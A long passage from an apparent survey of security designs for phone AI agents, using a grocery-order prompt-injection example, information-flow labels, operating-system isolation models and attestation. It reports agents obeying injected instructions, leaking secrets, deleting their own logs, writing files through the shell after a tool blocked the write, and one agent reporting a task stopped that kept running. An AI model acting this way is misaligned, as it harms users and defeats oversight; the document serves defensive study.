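For the grocery order with the stranger's extra line, suppose that the texting app and the grocery app both offer declared functions and that the phone uses a planner like FIDES with both of its checks. The labels might be:

| Variable | Source | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| shop | The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| address | The user's settings | Trusted | The user and the shop |
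| message | The group chat | Untrusted | The group |
| items | The quarantined model, from message | Untrusted | The group |
| number | The extra line in message | Untrusted | The group |
| code | The email provider's text | Untrusted | The user and the email provider |
| draft | Both code and number | Untrusted | The user |

The planner sees the user's request and plans to fetch the message, extract the items and order them from the shop for delivery to the address. The quarantined model reads the whole message, including the extra line, but is allowed to return only product names and quantities. At worst, the line produces an odd product name that the shop doesn't stock. The variables `number`, `code` and `draft` are never created, because no step in the plan requires them.

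The policy for placing the order must require the shop and the address to be trusted, but it can allow untrusted items, since the user asked for whatever was on the list. The shop isn't a member of the group chat, so the secrecy check alone would stop the agent from sending it the items. However, the planner chose this step before any untrusted text had reached it, which suggests that the user intended the disclosure, so the policy can allow the order.

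Now suppose the list is hard to parse, so the planner reads the message itself and its context becomes untrusted. If it then follows the extra line, fetches the code and writes the draft, both checks fail. Untrusted text influenced the decision to send, and the attacker, who may read everything in the group chat, isn't a permitted reader of the draft. The draft stays on the phone even though the planner followed the attacker's instruction. But the genuine order now fails the integrity check too, so the system has to refuse it or ask the user.

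If AOHP recognized the code as sensitive, it would give OpenClaw a placeholder instead. OpenClaw would read the extra line and might try to send the placeholder to the attacker. AOHP would then check where the code came from and where it was going, and would block the message or ask for consent. The policy can't forbid every use of a code, because one of the 30 benchmark tasks has the agent copy a login code from a bank's text into a note.

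### Objections and replies

The planner can't decide the steps in advance for a request like "do whatever Anna asks for in her message". Costa and colleagues found that this applies to about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks overall, but to over 40% of those in banking and Slack. FIDES deliberately blocks the many banking tasks that tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file.

For milder cases, Costa and colleagues suggest having the planner ask the quarantined model narrow questions. If an email may contain a meeting request, the planner asks whether there is one. If there is, the quarantined model fills in the date, time and participants, and the planner passes these to the calendar without reading them. An attacker could cause a false calendar entry but not a bank transfer. This approach works for Anna's message only if the user accepts a short list of things Anna may ask for. Costa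 and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their benchmark runs, so their practical value is untested.

Labels can also spread until they cover everything. The basic agent's fall from 84% to 42% shows how large the effect can be. It could be larger on a phone, because most of what an agent reads there comes from other people or from websites, and anything the agent remembers keeps its label. Keeping untrusted data in variables slows the spread, and so does labeling each field separately. Costa and colleagues also point to work by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), who identify the inputs that affected a model's answer and use only those inputs' labels. Planners could help by taking labels into account. In one Slack task, GPT-4o fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made its context untrusted and blocked the rest of the task.

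Separation also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying wrong values within a permitted plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that an injection in the user's calendar can still change the content of an email the program sends, even if the agent fixes that program in advance. Policies can protect the most important fields, such as the recipient. But if a policy required every value to be trusted, the agent couldn't order from someone else's shopping list.

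*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines how much protection to expect by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. Releasing a secret is acceptable if the reference agent would release it too; otherwise, the attack has succeeded. Ordering the twelve bottles of champagne is therefore not a breach, because the reference agent would order them too unless a price limit stopped it.

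Finally, taint tracking only works if sensitive data is labeled. AOHP relies on developers to mark sensitive fields and uses detection rules where they haven't. Verification codes follow recognizable patterns that Android already looks for, but a message that says where the spare key is hidden has no such pattern. If AOHP misses it, the full text enters the planner's context without a taint label, and the later checks don't apply to it. The system could treat every message as private, but then the labels would spread further and block more legitimate tasks.

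Like AgentKernel's checks, labels can't restrain an agent that has another route to the data, such as accessibility access. As Pirch and colleagues argue, labels need to be combined with isolation, separate privileges for each part and a check on every access.

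## The case for applying established operating-system security models

An AI agent that shows one user another user's data, or lets a downloaded program rewrite the agent's settings, has problems that the designers of shared computers worked on in the 1960s and 1970s. These problems have little to do with language models, and several papers from 2026 argue that agent developers should adopt the existing solutions, some of which phones already use, before inventing new ones.

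### Two ways to compare an agent with an operating system

Pirch and colleagues compare the language model to a user of a shared computer. Users make mistakes and fall for phishing emails, so an operating system doesn't rely on their good behaviour. In this comparison, the software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the model's context to memory. The security rules have to hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

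*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) argues that a modern agent is already an operating system because it shares a computer's resources among several tasks, controls access to them through a fixed set of tools, and keeps information from one session to the next. The "Ring 0" in the title is the processor's most privileged mode, normally reserved for the kernel.

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for each one in agents. They found that 11 worked in essentially the same way, 14 worked differently, and 65 had no counterpart. Most of the missing ones were protections, such as limits on memory use or a log that the logged program can't change. The other 26 existed but depended on the model complying or on a check that the agent could get around. Most of these findings are based on documentation and source code. The researchers also ran experiments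 on 25 of the mechanisms, which led them to reclassify two from "missing" to "present but weak".

A third paper, *When the Agent Becomes the Kernel* (2026) by Zhang, Sun and Shi, reaches a similar diagnosis. According to Li and colleagues, it calls the agent a "kernel-grade" principal, meaning that the agent has authority comparable to a kernel's but no trusted component checks each use of that authority.

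The two comparisons differ on the model's context. Pirch and colleagues treat it as memory, so they want each tool call to have its own small context, just as each program has its own memory. Li and colleagues treat the model and its context as the processor and leave both out of their map. They therefore mostly don't examine the mixing of the user's request with a stranger's text that makes prompt injection possible.

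### What failed in existing agents

Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They installed each agent in a virtual machine, restored the machine to a clean state before every test, and used a monitor in the Linux kernel to see what the agent actually did. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The attacker was either a person allowed to chat with the agent or the author of an add-on the agent had installed.

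The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and commands | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between tools | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent's code, settings and secrets on the computer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and connections | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
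| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

The third row is the best evidence that old defences work. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all five of those tests. The other three ran with some form of sandbox and failed only two of their 15 tests combined. Pirch and colleagues attribute both failures to small mistakes in how the developers applied the sandbox.

Two of the attacks succeeded against every agent. In one, an attacker asked for a secret that another user had told the agent, and the agent revealed it. In the other, the attacker told the agent to message a third person, and it did. This second attack is similar to what the stranger in the grocery example wants.

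These results depend partly on the model. In the main tests, which used the open model Qwen3.5, all 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw. When Pirch and colleagues reran the attacks with GPT-5.5, only five did. They didn't adapt their prompts to the stronger model, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. The results for IronClaw hardly changed, as the number of successful attacks fell from seven to six.

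Li and colleagues tested three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They ran each agent in a container without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and requested forbidden actions, which showed what the software would block regardless of the model. In others, a real model made the decisions, with five runs per test.

The table combines the two studies and adds the established defence for each failure.

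| Test | Result | Established defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for another user's secret | All four OpenClaw-like agents revealed it | Separate processes and storage for each user |
| Order a message to a third person | All four sent it | A filter on which accounts a tool may contact |
| Order the agent to delete its log entries | Three of the four did | A log outside the agent that programs can only add to |
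| Write a file outside the permitted folder | A shell command did so in all three coding agents when approval checks were off | One rule for the whole process, enforced by the kernel |
| Add a forged entry to a saved session | All three loaded it as a message from the user | An integrity check when the session resumes |
| Start a helper agent | The helper could write wherever its parent could, in 45 of 45 runs | Fewer rights for the helper from the start |
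| Read a secret key from another process of the same user | Possible with all three | A separate user ID for each program |
| Stop a running task | Claude Code reported success, but the process kept running | Control over a process and everything it starts |

The file test shows why the location of a check matters. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the folder even with approval checks off. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, which had no such rule, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. On a phone, screen automation could provide a similar way around a tool's checks.

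Android already gives each app its own user ID, so one app can't read another's process. A forged session is harder to prevent because the agent writes the record it later relies on, and an attacker who can edit that record can manipulate the agent without prompt injection.

Neither study included a phone agent, and neither added the missing defences and repeated the failed tests. Li and colleagues measured whether a boundary held, not how often a real attack would succeed. Several of the failures they found required someone to already have write access to the user's files.

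Even these papers don't claim that every operating-system defence works for agents. Li and colleagues list five problems where the usual defence depends on something agents lack. For instance, an operating system can enforce a rule such as "no payments before Friday" because programs can't change its clock. The three coding agents instead relied on tools for the time, and they accepted a false time in all 15 runs.

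### Capabilities

In most systems, a program requests a resource by name, and the system checks the program's permissions. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities as an alternative in 1966. A program without a capability for a file can't refer to that file.

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to a system folder, which also held the billing records. The compiler let users name a file for its debugging output. When one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, because the system checked the compiler's permissions rather than the user's. If users had needed to supply a capability for the output file, this user would not have had one for the billing file.

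Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, and the agent in the grocery example makes the same mistake. The stranger supplies a phone number, and the agent uses its own permission to text it. In a capability system, the agent would need a token for texting that number, which the grocery task wouldn't provide.

This protection depends on whose authority the system compares with the agent's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack using a set R of permitted pairs:

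(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent is allowed to read the salary database but the employee isn't, so the agent should refuse. On a personal phone, this test would allow the grocery attack, because the phone's owner is entitled to read the verification code. The stranger isn't, but the formula checks the rights of the user, not the stranger. Limiting an agent to its user's rights therefore does little on a phone with one owner, though it helps in a company.

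A program can also pass on a weaker version of a capability, but never a stronger one. Like AgentKernel, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule when one agent delegates work to another. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds a holder, a purpose and permitted destinations to the token, along with a way to cancel it. A helper that finds charcoal for the planner could then search the shop but not order, and it couldn't keep using its token after the task ended.

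For the grocery order, the agent would need only one token for reading the message and one for placing the order. But a token that lets the agent send messages doesn't restrict what it writes in them. Someone also has to choose the tokens for each task. If a model chooses them after reading the stranger's message, the stranger can influence the choice.

### Mandatory access control

SELinux on Android uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy overrides the choices of individual programs and users. SELinux labels each process and file, so an attacker who takes over a process is still limited to what the policy allows for that process's label.

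*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) applies this idea to an agent's tools. In one example, guests at a smart home can leave messages for the owner, and a guest writes one telling the agent to open the front door. The attack works if the owner asks the agent to read the messages and the agent opens the door.

The SEAgent system labels every agent, tool and database in advance. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which results led to which calls and checks the paths in it against its rules. It can then allow a call, block it or ask the user. For example, a smart-home rule might block any path from a guest's message to the door lock. SELinux would check each call separately, so it could miss this connection.

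SEAgent stopped every attack in the tests, which included two public benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues report that it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, they measured usefulness on API-Bank and an AWS benchmark, not on AgentDojo, where the policy checks in FIDES made the agent much less useful. The results therefore don't show that SEAgent avoids that loss. They also assume that the tools come from a trusted source and that the agent exceeds its rights only when an attacker prompts it to. Doubao violated the second assumption when it forwarded a passcode without any attack.

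On a phone, a rule could stop an agent that has read a stranger's message from going on to read the user's texts and then send a message. The planner would still be easy to deceive, but the rule would limit what the agent could do as a result. But labels set in advance are coarse. If one label covers the whole texting app, the rule also applies when the user asks the agent to read Anna's question about the party and look up the answer in another conversation.

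### Microkernels

A conventional kernel such as Linux contains drivers, file systems and network software, and a mistake in any of them can expose the whole machine. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions, such as memory management and message passing, and runs everything else as ordinary isolated programs. seL4 is the best-known microkernel designed for security. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification.

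A microkernel such as seL4 could run an agent as three separate programs: one that plans, one that reads messages, and one that acts. seL4 controls access with capabilities, so the program that reads messages could communicate with another program only if it had a capability for that connection. This would give a phone something close to a verified reference monitor for the connections between the programs.

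Foundation, which sells the Passport Prime security device, argues for this design on the grounds that a capable team can review a kernel of roughly 9,000 lines, while Linux has tens of millions. It also concedes that "a secure system can faithfully execute the wrong request". The proof for seL4 covers whether a message reached only its permitted recipient, but not whether the user wanted it sent.

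A small core isn't enough to make an agent secure either. Nanobot's core has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, and seven attacks still worked on it. Pirch and colleagues point out that moving functions out of the core helps only if those functions lose privileges in the process.

### Separate virtual machines and separate accounts

Qubes OS, a desktop system, divides the user's activities among virtual machines. A user might have one for banking, one for work and a disposable one for opening suspicious attachments. If an attachment takes over the disposable machine, the attacker still can't read the banking files. Qubes checks each request to copy a file between machines against a central policy, which can deny the request or require the user's approval.

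A phone could open each message the agent reads in a disposable virtual machine. The machine would return a list of products and then be deleted, so a successful attack couldn't leave instructions in the agent's memory. The planner and the executor would run outside it. Each machine needs memory and takes time to start, which matters more on a phone than on a desktop. Isolation also doesn't check the products on the list or show which instruction caused a transfer.

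Putting the whole agent in one compartment achieves less. NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a container, a lighter form of isolation than a virtual machine. The container protected the agent's code, settings and stored passwords, but 11 of the 16 attacks still succeeded. Most of those 11 took place inside the container or used messages that the agent was allowed to send. Li and colleagues found that most defences in the wider literature also protect the boundary between agent and computer.

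In the preview of agent workspace for Windows that Microsoft introduced in late 2025, an agent worked on its own desktop under its own Windows account, with access to certain folders such as Documents and Downloads. Windows could therefore apply permissions to the agent separately from the user and record the agent's actions under its own name.

Android has given each app its own user ID from the start, so an agent app on a phone already has the equivalent of a separate account. But when the agent uses another app, that app still runs under its own ID. A separate account also doesn't isolate the agent's planner from its perception component, because both run under the same ID.

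The table compares the five models.

| Model | Planner | Perception | Execution | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Can request only operations it has tokens for | One message instead of the whole inbox | One order at one shop | The content of a permitted message |
| Mandatory access control | Can't change the policy | Labels on sources | Blocks forbidden operations or paths | Differences between items with the same label |
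| Microkernel | Own program | Own program | Own program | Whether a permitted request is what the user wants |
| Separate virtual machines | Own machine | Disposable machine | Own machine | The meaning of what passes between machines |
| Separate account | Shares the agent's account | Limited to files the account may open | Own permissions and log entries | Actions carried out through other apps |

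These models usually complement each other. seL4 already uses capabilities, and a virtual machine can have its own access policy. None of them tracks secrecy or trust as finely as information-flow labels do, unless the designers add labels.

### AgenticOS and the grocery token

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the Chinese technology company Tencent, propose the most radical extension of these ideas in *AgenticOS*. They object that an ordinary system gives an agent general-purpose operations and then tries to restrict them. Opening a file and connecting to a server are each harmless alone, but together they let an agent send any file anywhere. An agent in AgenticOS would have neither operation.

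AgenticOS is a conceptual design. The paper reports no working system, no measurements and no attacks on a prototype. It describes the following process:

1. Before the agent starts, it submits a *manifest*, a structured list of what the task needs. The manifest names the documents to read, the permitted destinations, the servers and the steps that need human approval.
2. A program called Weaver compares the manifest with the agent's code and generates functions for the declared operations only.
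3. The agent starts in a sealed environment, the Agent Capsule, which contains those functions. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the capsule has no network function at all.
4. For each call, a component called the Logic Shutter checks a capability token, the labels on the data and the remaining budget.
5. A gateway outside the capsule carries out the approved operation. It also holds the passwords and keys, so the agent never has a copy to leak.

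A minimal kernel beneath these parts isolates memory, divides processor time and measures the code for attestation. The design permanently bans twelve general operations from the capsule, including those that open raw files, create network sockets and start other programs. The agent can still calculate and plan, but it can affect the outside world only through functions such as "send message" or "read declared document".

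A token is tied to the agent's identity, the manifest, the chain of requests and a budget. The paper gives no shopping example, but the two tokens for the grocery order might contain the following:

| Field | Token for reading the list | Token for placing the order |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The user's shopping agent, current version | The same agent |
| Task | Manifest for this grocery order | The same manifest |
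| Operation | Read declared document | Place grocery order |
| Resource | One message in the group chat | The ordering page of one shop |
| Data allowed | Text | Product names, quantities and the saved home address |
| Budget | One read | One order, up to €80 |
| Approval | None | The user confirms payment |
| Validity | Until the task ends | Until the task ends |

AgenticOS has no basic function for ordering groceries, so the shop or the phone maker would have to supply an added function, called a Skill. A developer or an agent can write a Skill, but the agent can't use it until it has passed automatic analysis and tests and been signed.

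If the model obeys the stranger's extra line, it still can't send the attacker the code, because it has no function for reading the email provider's text or for sending messages. The attacker can still add champagne up to the price limit. Unlike Aura, AgenticOS wouldn't need to ask the user about sending the code, because the agent couldn't make the request.

The protection depends largely on who writes the manifest. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues assume that it comes from a trusted source, but they also describe the agent as submitting it. For the grocery order, the phone could generate the manifest from the user's sentence before the agent reads the message, which again separates the planner from perception. If the agent wrote the manifest after reading the message, the stranger's line could lead it to add "read new texts" and "send message" to the list, and the tokens would then authorize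 the attack.

Permitted operations can also combine into a harmful one. The paper describes an agent that fetches data, summarizes it with a model, saves the summary and sends it out, with each step allowed on its own. It proposes labeling data by source, analyzing the possible paths in advance and asking a person about risky ones. A compromised agent could still hide information in its choice of words or the timing of its requests, and the paper's measures only reduce how much it can send this way. Even a very slow channel could leak a six-digit code, which contains only about 20 bits.

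Zhao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Existing software wouldn't run inside a capsule, and each call would pass through several components. The Logic Shutter would be more complex than the kernel beneath it, and both would have to be trustworthy. On a phone, the ban on general operations would also rule out screen automation, because a function that can tap anywhere is as general as the operations AgenticOS removes.

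### When the right message and the wrong one look the same

A text to an attacker looks the same as a text to a friend at the system-call level, which was also a problem for AgentKernel. A higher-level check could inspect the recipient and the content, but even that may not be enough.

The user might want to send a code to a new number, and an attacker might want a code sent to one of the user's contacts, such as a friend whose phone the attacker has stolen. The two cases differ in who gave the instruction, but neither message includes that information.

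*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* reports this limit for attacks on an agent's own stored state. Operating-system defences, including regular backups, were effective in most cases, but in a small number the operating system could not distinguish the attack from normal activity.

Defenders of the older models reply that an operating system can limit an attack's damage without recognising the attack. The results for the OpenClaw-like agents support this, because the sandboxes protected the agent's code and passwords without checking whether an action was malicious. All four agents still sent the attacker's message, though, which supports the objection. A filter on recipients might have blocked the message, but nobody tested one.

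How much the limit helps depends on the task. For the grocery order, it is narrow enough to keep the code safe. But suppose the user says, "Deal with my unread messages." The agent needs to read new texts, including the one with the code, and reply in the group chat, which includes the attacker. It has a valid token for each step, and its reply gives the attacker the code. To prevent this, the system would have to track where the code came from and who can read the chat, which capabilities and sandboxes don't do by themselves.

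## Where trust should be anchored

Capabilities, labels and permission ceilings restrain an agent only while genuine software enforces them. An attacker who replaces that software can approve any request, and malware that passes for the user's agent gets whatever trust the agent had. Everyone involved in a task therefore needs evidence that the right agent is acting under the right rules:

- An app needs to know that a request comes from the user's agent and not from an imitation.
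- The user needs to know that nobody has altered the agent or the checks on it.
- A remote service, such as a bank, can't inspect the phone and has to rely on something the phone can prove.

Designers disagree about where this evidence should come from. Aura relies on a protected area of the phone and a registry that certifies every agent. Google's newest system for Android puts personal data in a protected virtual machine. If the planner runs in the cloud, the phone also needs evidence about a server in someone else's data centre.

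### The chain from boot ROM to agent

Phones already check their software in stages as they start. Zou and colleagues extend this chain to Aura's Agent Kernel, the layer that carries all messages between agents:

1. The boot ROM, which is code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip, verifies the bootloader.
2. The bootloader checks the operating system and the Agent Kernel against public keys in the hardware.
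3. The trusted execution environment compares the Agent Kernel's code and settings with the expected *measurements*. A measurement is a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. If everything matches, the environment loads the Agent Kernel into protected memory and lets the rest of the phone call it.

If a check fails, the Agent Kernel doesn't load and the phone blocks all agent operations, so the agent never runs without supervision. Zou and colleagues call this failing closed.

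These checks protect the phone, but it needs attestation to prove to others what software it is running. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a typical exchange, in which a server holds the key to an encrypted AI model. A machine that needs the key first requests a single-use challenge. Its hardware then signs the challenge together with a measurement of the running software and a public key. The server checks that the signature traces back to a genuine manufacturer, that the certificate hasn't been revoked and that the challenge is fresh, so an old response won't work. If all three checks pass, the server encrypts the model's key for that machine. A bank could use the same exchange to check a phone before accepting an agent's request.

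Attestation can't detect when an attacker has extracted a key from the hardware, because signatures made with that key look the same as the hardware's own. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware. A measurement also describes software only as it was when it loaded, so it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program.

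### Aura's identity cards

A genuine Agent Kernel still has to recognise genuine agents. Doubao opened counterfeit apps because it went by names and icons, so Aura gives each agent a signed identity card. Zou and colleagues define it as

C_agent = Sign_GAR(DID_agent ∥ K_pub ∥ S_max)

The symbol ∥ joins the three parts, which the Global Agent Registry (GAR) signs. DID_agent identifies one combination of developer, app and user account. K_pub is the agent's public key. S_max limits what the agent may ever do, including which servers it may contact.

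A developer first registers with a vetted account and a signing key in secure hardware. Each phone then gets its own card when the user installs the agent or first logs in:

1. The Agent Kernel has the trusted execution environment create a pair of keys. The private key stays there, and the Agent Kernel gets only a handle for requesting signatures.
2. A system service sends the registry the identifier, the public key and the ceiling, which the developer has signed.
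3. The registry checks the ceiling against its policies, under which it would refuse a calculator that wanted the camera. If the ceiling passes, the registry signs the card.
4. The Agent Kernel stores the card and links it to the app's Android user ID and signing certificate.

The phone's secure boot chain contains the registry's root public keys, so the Agent Kernel can check a card by itself. An attacker who takes over Android can't substitute a different registry.

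Agents use their long-lasting cards to get temporary session tokens. When the System Agent (Aura's planner) starts, it presents its card and gets a token, which it shows whenever it calls an App Agent, the component that works inside one app. The Agent Kernel then checks the App Agent's card and gives it a token of its own. Each token expires if the process that received it restarts, and it works only for that process, so another app gains nothing by copying it.

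Before a sensitive action, the System Agent's model works out which permissions the step needs. The Agent Kernel checks whether that set, P_req, lies within the ceiling:

P_req ⊆ S_max

Suppose the grocery agent's card contains S_max = {search products, place orders, read the saved address}.

| Requested permissions | Within the ceiling? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {place orders, read the saved address} | Yes | The check passes. If the agent doesn't hold these permissions yet, the Agent Kernel asks the user. |
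| {place orders, read contacts} | No, because of "read contacts" | The Agent Kernel rejects the request without asking the user. |

The rejection is useful because the user can't be tricked into overriding it by a deceptive prompt. But the ceiling has to allow everything an agent might legitimately do, so a texting agent's ceiling allows it to text strangers.

An app or bank could also use the cards to distinguish a registered agent from a person or malware. With Android's declared functions, by contrast, the system vets the agent but doesn't identify it to the app.

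Aura still depends on the ordinary operating system to identify which process is calling. The Agent Kernel reads process numbers, user IDs and SELinux labels from records that the Linux kernel maintains. An attacker who controlled Linux could presumably relabel a hostile process as the grocery agent. The trusted execution environment would then sign that process's messages, so the attacker wouldn't need to steal the private key.

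The overhead of Aura's checks on a real phone is also unknown, because the simulated evaluation didn't test it. Some of the checks rely on models, and trusted execution environments on phones usually have little memory.

### Google's protected vault

Google's alternative starts by protecting the assistant's data. An assistant that knows the user well may keep an index connecting emails, messages and appointments, and anyone who took over Android could read all of it at once. On October 7, 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced Google's on-device AI seal, or AISeal, which keeps such data in a protected virtual machine.

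A *hypervisor* is software that runs virtual machines and divides the phone's memory among them. Android's is the protected Kernel Virtual Machine, or pKVM. It runs at a more privileged level than Android's Linux kernel and controls which memory that kernel can access. When a protected virtual machine starts, pKVM blocks Android from accessing that machine's memory. Android can start or stop the machine but can't read its contents, even after an attacker has taken over the Linux kernel.

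The virtual machine can also prove what software it is running. As it starts, each stage measures the next and passes on secrets that depend on the measurement. According to the online guide AOSP Books, one secret produces the keys for attestation and another produces the keys that encrypt stored data. An impostor's software would get different secrets, so it couldn't decrypt the user's files. For attestation to an outside party, a small virtual machine first proves to a remote server that it runs on a genuine device. It then checks the phone's other protected virtual machines and attests to them.

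SecurityWeek reports that Google obtained SESIP Level 5 certification for the pKVM hypervisor. Evaluators at this level assume skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The certificate covers the hypervisor but not the databases, models and agents that would run above it.

AISeal puts several services in one shared vault to save memory and battery. In Ang and Jiang's example, an assistant looks up the user's appointments and has a model summarize them, all inside the vault. Controls at the exit should let only the intended answer through to Android. Because the services share a vault, pKVM protects them from Android but not from each other. Keeping them separate depends on the vault's own access controls.

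Only part of this exists so far. *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*, a report from the Egyptian news site El Balad, distinguishes what Google has begun to release from what it plans.

| Part | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Isolated storage for personal data | Rolling out, but Google has not said which phones have it |
| AI models inside the vault | Planned, with no date |
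| Agents inside the vault | Planned, with no date |
| Direct access from the vault to the phone's AI accelerator | In development |
| Support in phone chips | MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro; Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, with no models named |

El Balad warns that a phone with a suitable chip doesn't necessarily run its assistant inside the vault. A large model would run slowly there because the vault lacks access to the accelerator. Until Google moves the models into the vault, they have to process personal data outside it, where Android's ordinary defences apply.

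Even the full design would leave much of the grocery order outside the vault. The texting app keeps its own copy of the messages in ordinary Android, so an attacker who controlled Android could read the verification code there. The grocery app also runs in Android and has to receive the order from the vault, so the attacker could change the order on the way. The attacker could also give the agent a false message.

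The exit controls face a harder problem. If an agent inside the vault followed the stranger's extra line, it would try to send a text message containing six digits, and the controls would have to recognise that the user hadn't asked for that message. El Balad notes that the vault doesn't guarantee that every answer will be free of leaks.

Phone makers could also build a vault on other hardware. Islet, an open-source project, uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture to run Android services in isolated areas called realms, which also offer attestation and encrypted storage.

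### When the planner runs in the cloud

The most capable models are too large for a phone, so the planner may have to run on a company's servers. The phone then has to decide whether it can send personal data to a particular server. Apple and Google both use attestation for this.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists its five requirements:

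- Stateless computation: the server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technology has to enforce the promises, so a company policy isn't enough.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no special way into a running server, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one user without attacking the system broadly.
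- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Before an iPhone sends a request, it compares the server's attestation with a public log of Apple's software releases. It then encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it.

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run on Google Cloud. CIO Dive reports that this extension serves demanding tasks such as agentic tool use. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware: NVIDIA's protection for its graphics processors, Intel's for the main processors, and Google's Titan chip as the root of trust. Apple says it keeps "complete control" of the software, according to Fierce Network's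 *Apple tries to prove trust is portable with Google Cloud private AI*. But an iPhone user whose request goes to Google Cloud depends on hardware from three more companies.

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, also links several servers. The phone connects to a front-end server whose AMD processor encrypts the server's memory, so Google shouldn't be able to read it even though it operates the machine. The front-end server then opens encrypted channels to other servers, including those that run the model on Google's AI chips (TPUs). A server can join only after passing attestation. Google calls this "transitive trust" in its technical brief. The phone doesn't have to check every server, but one badly checked server could expose the data.

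Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute. They examined the architecture, the encrypted channels and the TPU platform. The review excluded the AMD-based platform that isolates the front-end server's memory and the phone apps that use the service. It therefore provides little evidence about the hardware at the start of the chain or about which data the apps send.

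The TPUs may also have been less well protected than the main processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips, to secure* covers a newer system, the TPU 8tx, which AMD and Google call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. In the 8tx, AMD's processor checks each TPU's identity and settings before giving it direct access to protected memory.

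Google also plans to add memory to Private AI Compute. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that the memory would be stored on the servers and the keys on users' devices, so an assistant could continue a task on another device. Apple's rule against keeping data limits what a later break-in can reveal, and storing memory removes some of that protection. If the agent saved the stranger's extra line in its memory, the line could also mislead it again weeks later, even if Google encrypted the memory well.

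Attestation on the server covers only the server. If the cloud planner calls a shop's website or returns a plan to the phone, the data leaves the attested environment. Using a cloud planner also sends message text to a company's server, where its secrecy depends on the server's hardware and software, whereas end-to-end encryption prevents the messaging company from reading it at all. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone.

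### Comparing the anchors

| | Aura | AISeal | Attested cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing base | Boot chain, trusted execution environment, Agent Kernel, registry, and Linux for identifying processes | Boot chain, pKVM and the software in the vault | The phone, the server's chips and software, and the company that signs the software |
| Performance limits | Protected memory and extra checks on sensitive calls | The phone's memory and battery, and for now no direct use of the AI accelerator | Network delay, and no service without a connection |
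| Harmless failure | The Agent Kernel doesn't load, so no agent runs | Android stops the vault, so the agent loses its data | An outage stops the planner |
| Dangerous failure | Someone steals the registry's signing key and certifies hostile agents | A flaw in pKVM exposes the whole vault | Someone extracts a hardware key and runs a false server |

AISeal has the smallest trusted computing base for keeping data secret, because it doesn't rely on Android for that. It has also started to reach users, unlike Aura and AgenticOS, the other two phone designs discussed here. But Google built it to protect data, and it has no equivalent of Aura's identity cards, so an agent in the vault would still need some way to show a bank which agent it is and what it may do.

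The designs can therefore work together. A phone could use a protected virtual machine to store personal data and check the agent's actions, and send only a small part of each task to an attested server. The component that checks those actions would still need trustworthy information from Android about which app was calling it.

### Genuine code can make a bad decision

Critics can object that attestation proves which software is running but not that the agent's decision is sound. In the grocery example, the phone might start correctly, the agents might hold valid cards, and a genuine cloud server might run the planner. The planner could still obey the stranger, and the texting agent could send the code without exceeding its ceiling. Measuring the model wouldn't help, because the same model makes both good and bad decisions.

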